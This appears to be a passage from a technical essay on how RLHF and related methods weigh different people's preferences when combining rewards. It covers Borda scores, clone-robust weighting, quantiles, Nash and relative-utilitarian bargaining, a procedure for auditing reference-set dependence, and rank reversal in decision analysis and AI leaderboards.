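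$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a,c \sim D}\big[P(a \succ c)\,\log \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big)\big]$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each r(a) is zero, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim D}\big[\sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big)\big] = B(a)$$

So the win rate that the fitted rewards predict for a equals its actual win rate. Let f(t) be the average of σ(t − r(c)) over D. This function is the same for every response and always increases with t. Since B(a) = f(r(a)), one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

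The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward that can be set independently for each response. A real reward function has to generalize across responses, and can do worse. Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which a linear reward function ranks a response below one that every annotator likes less.

Changing D can reverse the order of two responses. Suppose Ana and Ben provide equally many comparisons and always pick the response they value more. They disagree about x against y, x against z, and y against w, but both prefer x to w and y to z. Writing D(w) and D(z) for the shares of w and z, the scores are

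$$B(x) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 D(w), \qquad B(y) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 D(z)$$

If z makes up 40% of the sampled responses and w 10%, x scores 0.55 and y scores 0.70. Swapping the shares of z and w also swaps the two scores. Pooling therefore doesn't remove the influence of the bad responses, even though the calculation doesn't use anyone's spread.

Ranks don't prevent manipulation either. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences. If z and w are equally common, x and y tie. But if Ben pretends to prefer w to x, x's score falls to 0.5 and y wins.

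### Near-duplicates

D(z) also rises if the model writes z in many slightly different ways. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, call a method robust to approximate clones if it gives two very similar responses nearly the same reward and adding the second barely changes any existing reward. They prove that the standard fit, with the usual penalty on large rewards, is not robust in this sense.

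Procaccia and colleagues' remedy gives each response a weight equal to the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other sampled response. The fit multiplies each comparison by the weights of the two responses compared. For example, three responses at corners of a square, at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1) changes the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The third response and its copy get 0.025 and 0.395, for a total of 0.42, compared with 0.375 for the third response alone. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust if people's rewards change smoothly from one response to the next.

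Procaccia and colleagues tested the standard and weighted fits on the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard fit gave the highest average reward to descriptions about romance with the original data, and to descriptions about art after the researchers added near-copies. The weighted fit hardly changed. The researchers say they can't tell from this simulated case how often near-copies cause trouble in practice.

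The weights depend on how the developer represents responses as points, how they measure distance, and where the space ends. In the Paris test, the space was a high-dimensional cube of text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Other choices gave similar results. But a bizarre response far from all the others can represent a large region and so receive a large weight, which a developer who wants D to reflect what users read would have no reason to give it.

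### Win rates for each person

With separate reward functions, a developer can convert each person's rewards into win rates before adding them. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) does this conversion for a single reward. It samples responses to the same prompt from a base model and scores a response by the share of them that have a lower reward, counting ties as half. This win rate is the response's quantile. If no two responses have equal rewards and each is very improbable, the scores of the base model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the reward function.

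Using quantiles for Ana and Ben would equalize the range, the standard deviation and every other measure of spread. But like other per-prompt scales, quantiles would ignore how much each prompt matters to anyone.

Quantiles also discard the strength of each preference, since any transformation that preserves the order of a person's rewards leaves the quantiles unchanged. If people always pick what they value more, the average of their quantile scores is the Borda score with D set to the base model. So a developer who learns a separate reward function for each person, converts these to quantiles and adds them gets the same order as a pooled fit to comparisons of responses from the base model.

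*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that keeps some information about preference strength. It infers a short numerical description of each user from a few comparisons and uses that description to predict the user's rewards. Because the predicted rewards had vastly different scales for different users, the method scores an outcome by the average predicted probability that the user would prefer it to others from a fixed dataset. This scaling improved performance in simulated robot tasks where training combined many users' rewards.

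Two people's scores can have very different spreads within the range from 0 to 1, so keeping every score in that range does not make the scale consistent across users, as they argue it does. With x, y, z and w as the comparison set, Ana's preference for x over y and Ben's for y over x are each worth 0.21. If the fit had made all of Ben's rewards ten times smaller, his preference would be worth 0.025, and if ten times larger, 0.50. The method reduces the effect of the unit of a person's rewards but doesn't remove it, so a person who chooses erratically still counts for less.

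### Doing without a comparison distribution

The distribution of comparisons also affects how much welfare is lost in training. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best average utility a model could achieve and the average utility it achieves. Their bounds depend on β, which is higher when people more reliably pick the response they value more. If the model may move any distance from its starting point, the distortion of RLHF is at least about β for large β and at most on the order of β². If the model has to stay close to its starting point, the distortion can grow exponentially with β, and it can be unbounded when the two responses in a pair are not sampled independently.

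An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for the policy with the best worst-case win rate against any other permitted policy. Its distortion is about β/2 for large β, however the developer samples the pairs, and no method can guarantee less when each person supplies one comparison. For a single prompt with no limit on how far the model may move, it produces the same kind of lottery that Brandl and Brandt's rule finds for circular majorities. In Ana and Ben's case, x and y tie however often z and w appear in the comparisons, because neither x nor y loses to anything.

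The developer still has to decide which policies the model may adopt. Exact copies of a response don't affect the lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that approximate copies can, however close they are. Gölz and colleagues' bound on the loss assumes that everyone's utilities already lie on a common scale between 0 and 1, so it can't justify that scale.

### Bargaining

Economists who study bargaining have a rule that does without a unit. The Nash bargaining solution, named after the same John Nash, chooses the outcome that maximizes the product of everyone's gains over a disagreement point d, the outcome if they fail to agree:

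$$\prod_i \big(u_i(a) - u_i(d)\big)$$

Multiplying Ben's utilities by 10 multiplies every product by 10, so the ranking stays the same. To see what happens to the weights, take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Person i's weight for small changes is then

$$w_i(a) = \frac{1}{u_i(a) - u_i(d)}$$

so the people who have gained least, each measured in their own units, have the most influence over the next change.

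The result does, however, depend on the zero point, which is the value of disagreement. If disagreement is worth −1 to both Ana and Ben, x gives them gains of 2 and 1, y gives them gains of 1 and 2, and both products are 2. If disagreement is worth −2 to Ana and still −1 to Ben, the products are 3 for x and 4 for y, so y wins. Ana loses influence because disagreement is now worse for her.

A language model has no obvious disagreement point. It could be a refusal, the current model's response or whatever users would do without the product. Choosing the current model favours the people it already serves well, because their gains are smaller. *OneTrans-GSR* combines its range-normalized objectives with a weighted geometric mean, a product of this kind. In effect, it uses the worst sampled score on each objective as the disagreement point, though these scores may come from different lists. It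 also sets a small positive minimum so that one bad score can't reduce the product to zero.

In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2024) objects to how the Nash solution treats lotteries. If an arbitrator has to give an indivisible item to one of two people, giving it to either one makes the product of their gains zero, while tossing a coin gives each an expected gain of a half and so a product of a quarter. The Nash solution therefore ranks the coin toss strictly above both of its possible results. Someone who ranks gambles by expected utility can't do that, because a gamble is never worth more than its best result. Peitler suggests that much of the coin toss's appeal comes from people enjoying a fair procedure or using it to break ties, and that fairness requires equal consideration rather than equal prospects.

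He proposes the relative utilitarian solution, which maximizes

$$\sum_i \frac{u_i(a) - u_i(d)}{m_i - u_i(d)}$$

where m_i is person i's utility from their best feasible outcome, and nobody may end up worse off than at d. This is range normalization with the disagreement point as the bottom of everyone's scale. Peitler derives it from six axioms. Two of them require that allowing lotteries never makes the group strictly better or worse off, and another allows the removal of an unchosen outcome to change the result only if it was somebody's best.

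The two solutions differ on that last condition for Ana and Ben. With disagreement set at −1 for both, x and y tie. Adding a response that Ana values at 1.5 and Ben at −1 raises Ana's best possible gain from 2 to 2.5. Then x scores 2/2.5 + 1/2 = 1.3 and y scores 1/2.5 + 1 = 1.4, so y wins. The Nash products of x and y are still equal, and the new response has a product of zero. If the model may randomize, the Nash solution is an even mixture of x and y both before and after the addition.

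The Nash product therefore needs the smaller reference but more information about strength of preference than comparisons often provide. Halpern and colleagues point out that one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per person are enough if people's preferences meet certain structural conditions.

| Method | What the developer still has to choose | What no longer affects the result |
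|---|---|---|
| Two anchors | Two responses that everyone ranks the same way | All other responses |
| Log-sigmoid centring | A reference response or percentile, and a unit for each person | The offset of each prompt |
| Pooled Bradley–Terry fit | The distribution of responses in the comparisons | Any measure of each person's spread |
| Fit weighted by region | A space of responses and a measure of distance | Near-duplicates, approximately |
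| Quantiles for each person | The model that supplies the comparison responses | The zero, the unit and the strength of each preference |
| Average win probability for each person | The comparison responses, and a unit for each person | The zero |
| Nash learning | The policies that the model may adopt | How often each response appears in the comparisons |
| Nash bargaining | The disagreement point | The unit, and unchosen outcomes |
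| Relative utilitarian bargaining | The disagreement point and the set of feasible outcomes | The unit, and unchosen outcomes that are nobody's best |

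## Testing whether the reference set decides the outcome

Every method so far requires the developer to choose a reference, which may be a set of responses, a pair of anchors or a disagreement point. An auditor of the finished system needs to know how much that reference affected the outcome. A different set can change everyone's weight without changing any winner, or it can change one weight slightly and reverse hundreds of the system's choices. The audit recovers each person's weight, recomputes it under several other defensible sets, finds which of the system's choices reverse, and reports their share.

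### Recovering the weights

The auditor needs each person's raw reward for every stored response, and the combined score that training uses. The documentation may list the weights, but it's worth checking them against the scores. For two responses to the same prompt, the subtracted constants cancel, so the difference in combined score is

$$\Delta T = w_A\,\Delta u_A + w_B\,\Delta u_B$$

Each pair of responses gives one equation for the weights. Suppose Ana prefers x to y by 1, Ben prefers y to x by 1.2, and x's combined score is 0.5 lower than y's. In another pair, Ana prefers the first response by 0.5, Ben prefers it by 0.4, and its combined score is 1.0 higher. The only weights that fit both pairs are 1.00 for Ana and 1.25 for Ben. With more people, the auditor needs at least as many pairs as people, and preferably far more, to see whether one list of weights fits all the scores.

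If no single list of weights fits the system's choices, the system may be computing new weights for each prompt or limiting extreme rewards. A quick check is to score responses x and y as a pair and then again in a set of eight. If their order changes, the weights probably depend on which responses are being compared. If GRPO has normalized the total reward, the auditor can recover only the ratios between weights, but those ratios are enough to determine the winner.

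If switching to another reference set lowers Ben's weight from 1.25 times Ana's to 0.625 times, his relative weight has halved, whatever the units of their raw rewards. The 1.25 alone doesn't mean that Ben has more influence than Ana, because those units are arbitrary.

### When x wins

Let g_A be the amount by which Ana prefers x to y, and g_B the amount by which Ben prefers y to x. With weights of 1/s_A and 1/s_B, x wins exactly when

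$$\frac{g_A}{s_A} > \frac{g_B}{s_B} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{s_B}{s_A} > \frac{g_B}{g_A}$$

The choice of reference set affects only the left-hand ratio, because the right-hand ratio depends only on the dispute. In the example, g_B/g_A is 1.2, so x wins only if Ben's spread on the reference set is more than 1.2 times Ana's.

The auditor now picks other sets that the developer could have justified before seeing anyone's weight. The auditor should list them before calculating anything, since hand-picked sets could make the system look either stable or fragile. Here are four, using standard deviations:

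| Reference set | Ana's spread | Ben's spread | s_B/s_A | Ana's weighted preference for x | Ben's weighted preference for y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 responses from the starting model | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.50 | y |
| Responses from several models | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.1 | 1.25 | 1.36 | y |
| Responses varied on request | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.3 | 1.00 | 0.92 | x |
| Starting model's responses after a quality filter | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.6 | 2.00 | 1.50 | x |

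Two sets choose y and two choose x, so the developer's choice of set decided this dispute.

For two people, only the lowest and highest ratios matter. If x wins at 0.8 and at 1.6, it wins at every ratio in between, even when the prompt has many other responses. So the auditor can calculate g_B/g_A for every disputed pair of responses and count how many of these values fall between 0.8 and 1.6.

Suppose the auditor checks 1,000 prompts with two responses each. Ana and Ben disagree on 400 of them, and on 60 of those the winner depends on the reference set. The reversal share is 6% of all prompts but 15% of disputes. An audit should report both, because adding prompts on which everybody agrees would lower the first figure without making the system less dependent on its reference set. It should also report how close the reversed choices were, since a reversal between near-ties matters less than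 one that leaves somebody much worse off.

A reversal share also means little without the list of sets used to calculate it. *BenchScope* (2026) gives an example from AI evaluation, where the weights apply to six benchmarks instead of people. In 10,000 random weightings, the top model changed 12% of the time when the weights stayed close to equal, 38% when every weighting was equally likely, and 63% when the weights were usually very unequal. An auditor who tries only sets similar to the developer's will find few reversals.

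### Many people

With more than two people, no single ratio determines the winner, so the auditor has to recompute everyone's weight under each reference set and add up the weighted rewards again. This takes little compute once the reward functions have scored the responses. For 1,000 people, 1,000 prompts and eight responses to each prompt, the auditor reweights eight million stored rewards.

Changes in many people's weights may cancel out. Suppose 525 people prefer x and 475 prefer y, each with a weighted preference of 1, so x leads by 50. If a new reference set changes every weight independently by about 20%, x's lead typically changes by about 6. But if the new set adds responses on a topic that matters to everyone who prefers x, and all their weights fall by 20%, x's total falls to 420 and y wins by 55. The auditor should look for groups whose weights move together.

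To find who caused a reversal, the auditor can split the change in x's lead into one term per person:

$$\text{change in } x\text{'s lead} = \sum_i (w_i' - w_i)\,\big(u_i(x) - u_i(y)\big)$$

where w_i′ is the weight under the new set. It helps to multiply all the new weights by one common factor first, so that the median person's weight stays the same. This doesn't affect any ranking. The largest terms then show whose change in weight moved the result.

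Unlike choosing between stored responses, training also changes which responses the model writes. If the reversal share is high, the developer should train small models with the two most different lists of weights and compare the models' responses.

### Stress tests

Comparing whole sets can show that the winner changes. Stress tests alter one thing at a time to find out why.

**Removing the lowest-rated responses.** In the first set above, 95 ordinary responses have a mean of 0 for both people and standard deviations of 0.5 for Ana and 0.8 for Ben. Ana scores the other five at −4 and Ben scores them at −0.8. Those five responses double Ana's standard deviation and leave Ben's almost unchanged. Removing them raises s_B/s_A from 0.8 to 1.6, which is why the quality filter made x win. The sign of this failure is that one person's weight jumps while everyone else's barely changes. The auditor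 should read the five responses. If they're garbled text, they don't belong in the set. If they're advice that could seriously harm Ana, they may be good evidence that x and y differ little by comparison.

**The auditor can add dominated responses**, which nobody would choose. For example, adding one response that Ana scores at −6 and Ben at −0.8 to the filtered set of 95 raises Ana's standard deviation from 0.50 to 0.79. The ratio falls from 1.6 to 1.02, which is enough to make y win. Under range normalization, the auditor should place the added response below somebody's current minimum, because one inside everybody's range has no effect.

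One test is to duplicate a cluster of responses. Copying the five disliked responses in the first set lowers the ratio from 0.80 to 0.63. Response y still beats x, but the winner changes in every dispute where g_B/g_A lies between those two numbers. Exact copies shouldn't affect range normalization, so any change under that method points to a bug in the code. It is also useful to test close paraphrases, because a system that merges identical texts may miss them.

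**Changing the prompt mix.** In the earlier two-topic example, Ana's rewards had a standard deviation of 2 on topic P and 0.5 on topic Q, while Ben's was 1 on both. If g_B/g_A is 1.2, x wins only when fewer than about 12% of the prompts are on P. A threshold close to the mix the developer used is a warning sign. If P made up 10% of last month's traffic, an ordinary change in what people ask could reverse the result.

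The auditor draws 100 responses at random from the first set, allowing repeats, recalculates the weights, and repeats this many times. In about 4% of these samples, at most one of the responses that Ana dislikes appears, and x wins. This is estimation noise, because it would almost never happen with 400 responses in the same proportions. The quality filter would still raise the ratio to 1.6 with the larger set, so its effect is true dependence on the set. When the set covers many prompts, the auditor should resample whole prompts, and also refit the reward functions to resampled comparisons, since the scores contain errors too.

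### Rank reversal in decision analysis

Decision analysts have studied the same problem since the 1980s. Multi-criteria decision analysis ranks options such as cars or suppliers by scoring them on several criteria, which correspond to Ana and Ben. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) defines rank reversal as a change in the ranking after a modification that should make no difference, such as adding an option or a near-duplicate. It traces systematic study of the problem to Belton and Gear, who found that adding a dominated or nearly identical option could reorder the others in the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a method that derives scores from pairwise comparisons. Saaty and Vargas replied that a new option can legitimately change the context of a decision, and Pearce later made a similar argument against Arrow.

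According to *Multi-Weight Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (2023), some form of rank reversal occurs in virtually every method. It suggests removing every option that the best one dominates and ranking the rest again. In methods that rescale each criterion over the current options, the normalization itself can cause reversals, as Edalatpanah (2026), in *PEJWAK*, finds in a supplier-selection example. *A VIKOR and TOPSIS focused reanalysis of the MADM methods* (2020) repeatedly removes the worst option and reports that a logarithmic normalization stayed stable where conventional ones did less well. But its two examples are little evidence that reversals can't happen with logarithmic normalization.

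The best figures on how common reversals are come from Cabral, Giarda and colleagues (2025), in *Closing a 17-Year Gap*. They reproduced 27 worked examples from 20 published methods and ran three tests on each:

| Test | Examples that passed |
|---|---|
| The winner stays first when a losing option gets somewhat worse | 26 of 27 |
| Comparing options two at a time produces no cycles | 23 of 27 |
| Those pairwise results rebuild the original ranking exactly | 14 of 27 |

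Nine examples had no cycles but still failed the third test. Cabral and colleagues explain that many methods compute their normalization constants from all the options present, so scoring all the options together can give a different result from scoring them one pair at a time. The methods' inventors had chosen these examples to show their methods working well.

The high pass rate on the first test is weaker evidence than it seems, because when Cabral and colleagues worsen an option, they limit the change by its distance from the next one down. The test therefore doesn't introduce anything as extreme as the response that Ana scored at −6. A single test can also miss a lot. In their case study of nine cryptocurrencies, Bitcoin stayed first after every change, but the three currencies just below it formed a cycle.

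### Asking for weights together with ranges

Decision analysts also have to ask people how much each criterion should count. The answer means little without the range of values on each criterion. Swing weighting includes that range in the question by asking how much moving from the worst to the best value on one criterion matters compared with the same move on another.

*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) illustrates the problem with a car buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. Range normalization stretches that $200 difference across the full scale from 0 to 10, and the cheapest car wins 7.0 to 4.1, although the other two are worse only on price. Adjusting the weights fully for the narrow price range would reduce the weight on price to about 0.18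 and make the most expensive car the clear winner.

People rarely adjust that far. Monat reports one experiment in which adjustment, measured from 0 (none) to 1 (full), was 0.62 for swing weighting and 0.12 for asking directly about importance. With an adjustment of 0.62, the cheapest car still wins by 5.1 to 4.9. Monat recommends a global scale instead, with end points taken from the buyer's experience or imagination. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) distinguishes global scales, whose limits don't depend on the options, from local ones, whose limits do. For reward functions, a global scale brings back the problem of choosing extremes that nobody has observed.

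An auditor can still ask whoever approved the weights the swing question, which is whether one standard deviation for Ana matters as much as one for Ben on a given set of responses. If they say yes for both the starting model's responses and the filtered ones, their answers conflict. Ben's standard deviation is the same on both sets, but Ana's is half as large on the filtered set, so it should matter half as much there. The experiments suggest that many people would say yes both times.

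### Irrelevant models in AI benchmarks

Some AI leaderboards rank models by their mean win rate, which is how often a model beats the others, averaged over tasks. This is a Borda score, with the other models as the reference set. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, give an example with three models and nine tasks in which the first two models tie with 10 wins each. They then add a fourth model, which the second beats on every task. The second model now has 19 wins and the first has 16, although the original three keep the same order on each task.

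On 11 real leaderboards, Zhang and Hardt ranked only the top fifth of the models, then searched the rest for the additions that would change that ranking most. On more than half of the leaderboards, at least one model moved half the possible distance or more. Seven of these leaderboards had only 26 models, so half the distance was about two places. Because Zhang and Hardt searched for harmful additions, the results are closer to a worst case than to the effect of ordinary leaderboard growth.

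Stanford's HELM project ranked models by mean win rate on earlier leaderboards. *HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025) replaced it with the mean score, partly because the win rate depends on which models are in the comparison. It rescales 1-to-10 scores to a 0-to-1 range using 1 and 10 as fixed end points, so adding a model can't change the scale.

A rule that depends less on the reference set may be easier to manipulate in other ways. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer et al., 2026) calculates how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model first. On a leaderboard with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median was 22 tasks under the mean win rate and 13 under the mean score, which depends less on which models are compared. An auditor who recommends a less set-dependent rule should check what else the change makes easier to manipulate.

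### What to publish

Outsiders can repeat the audit only if the developer publishes enough detail. A record might look like this:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Reference set | 2,000 prompts in the proportions of February traffic, eight responses to each, identical texts merged |
| Source of responses | Half from the starting model and half from the same model when asked to vary its values, with the prompts and sampling settings |
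| Date | Responses sampled on 3 March, weights frozen on 10 March, next measurement in September |
| Resulting weights | The measure of spread, each group's spread and weight, and the same figures for every other set tested |
| Who chose them | The people who proposed and approved the set, and whether they had already seen the weights |
| Reversals | 6% of all prompts and 15% of disputes across four named sets |

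Publishing individual weights could reveal private information, since a very small spread shows that someone hardly cares about a topic. The developer can publish weights by group and show each person their own. The exact texts of the reference responses should stay private until people have finished giving comparisons, because anyone who knows them in advance can raise their own weight by pretending to be indifferent between them.

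The reviewer should be independent of the programme under review, as the Government Analysis Function advises. For example, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre audited the 2025 Global Innovation Index, which ranks economies using 78 indicators. It varied the weights, the estimates of missing data and the formula for combining scores. Every published rank fell within its simulated 90% interval. A very wide interval would also contain the published rank, so an audit should report the width of each interval next to the result.
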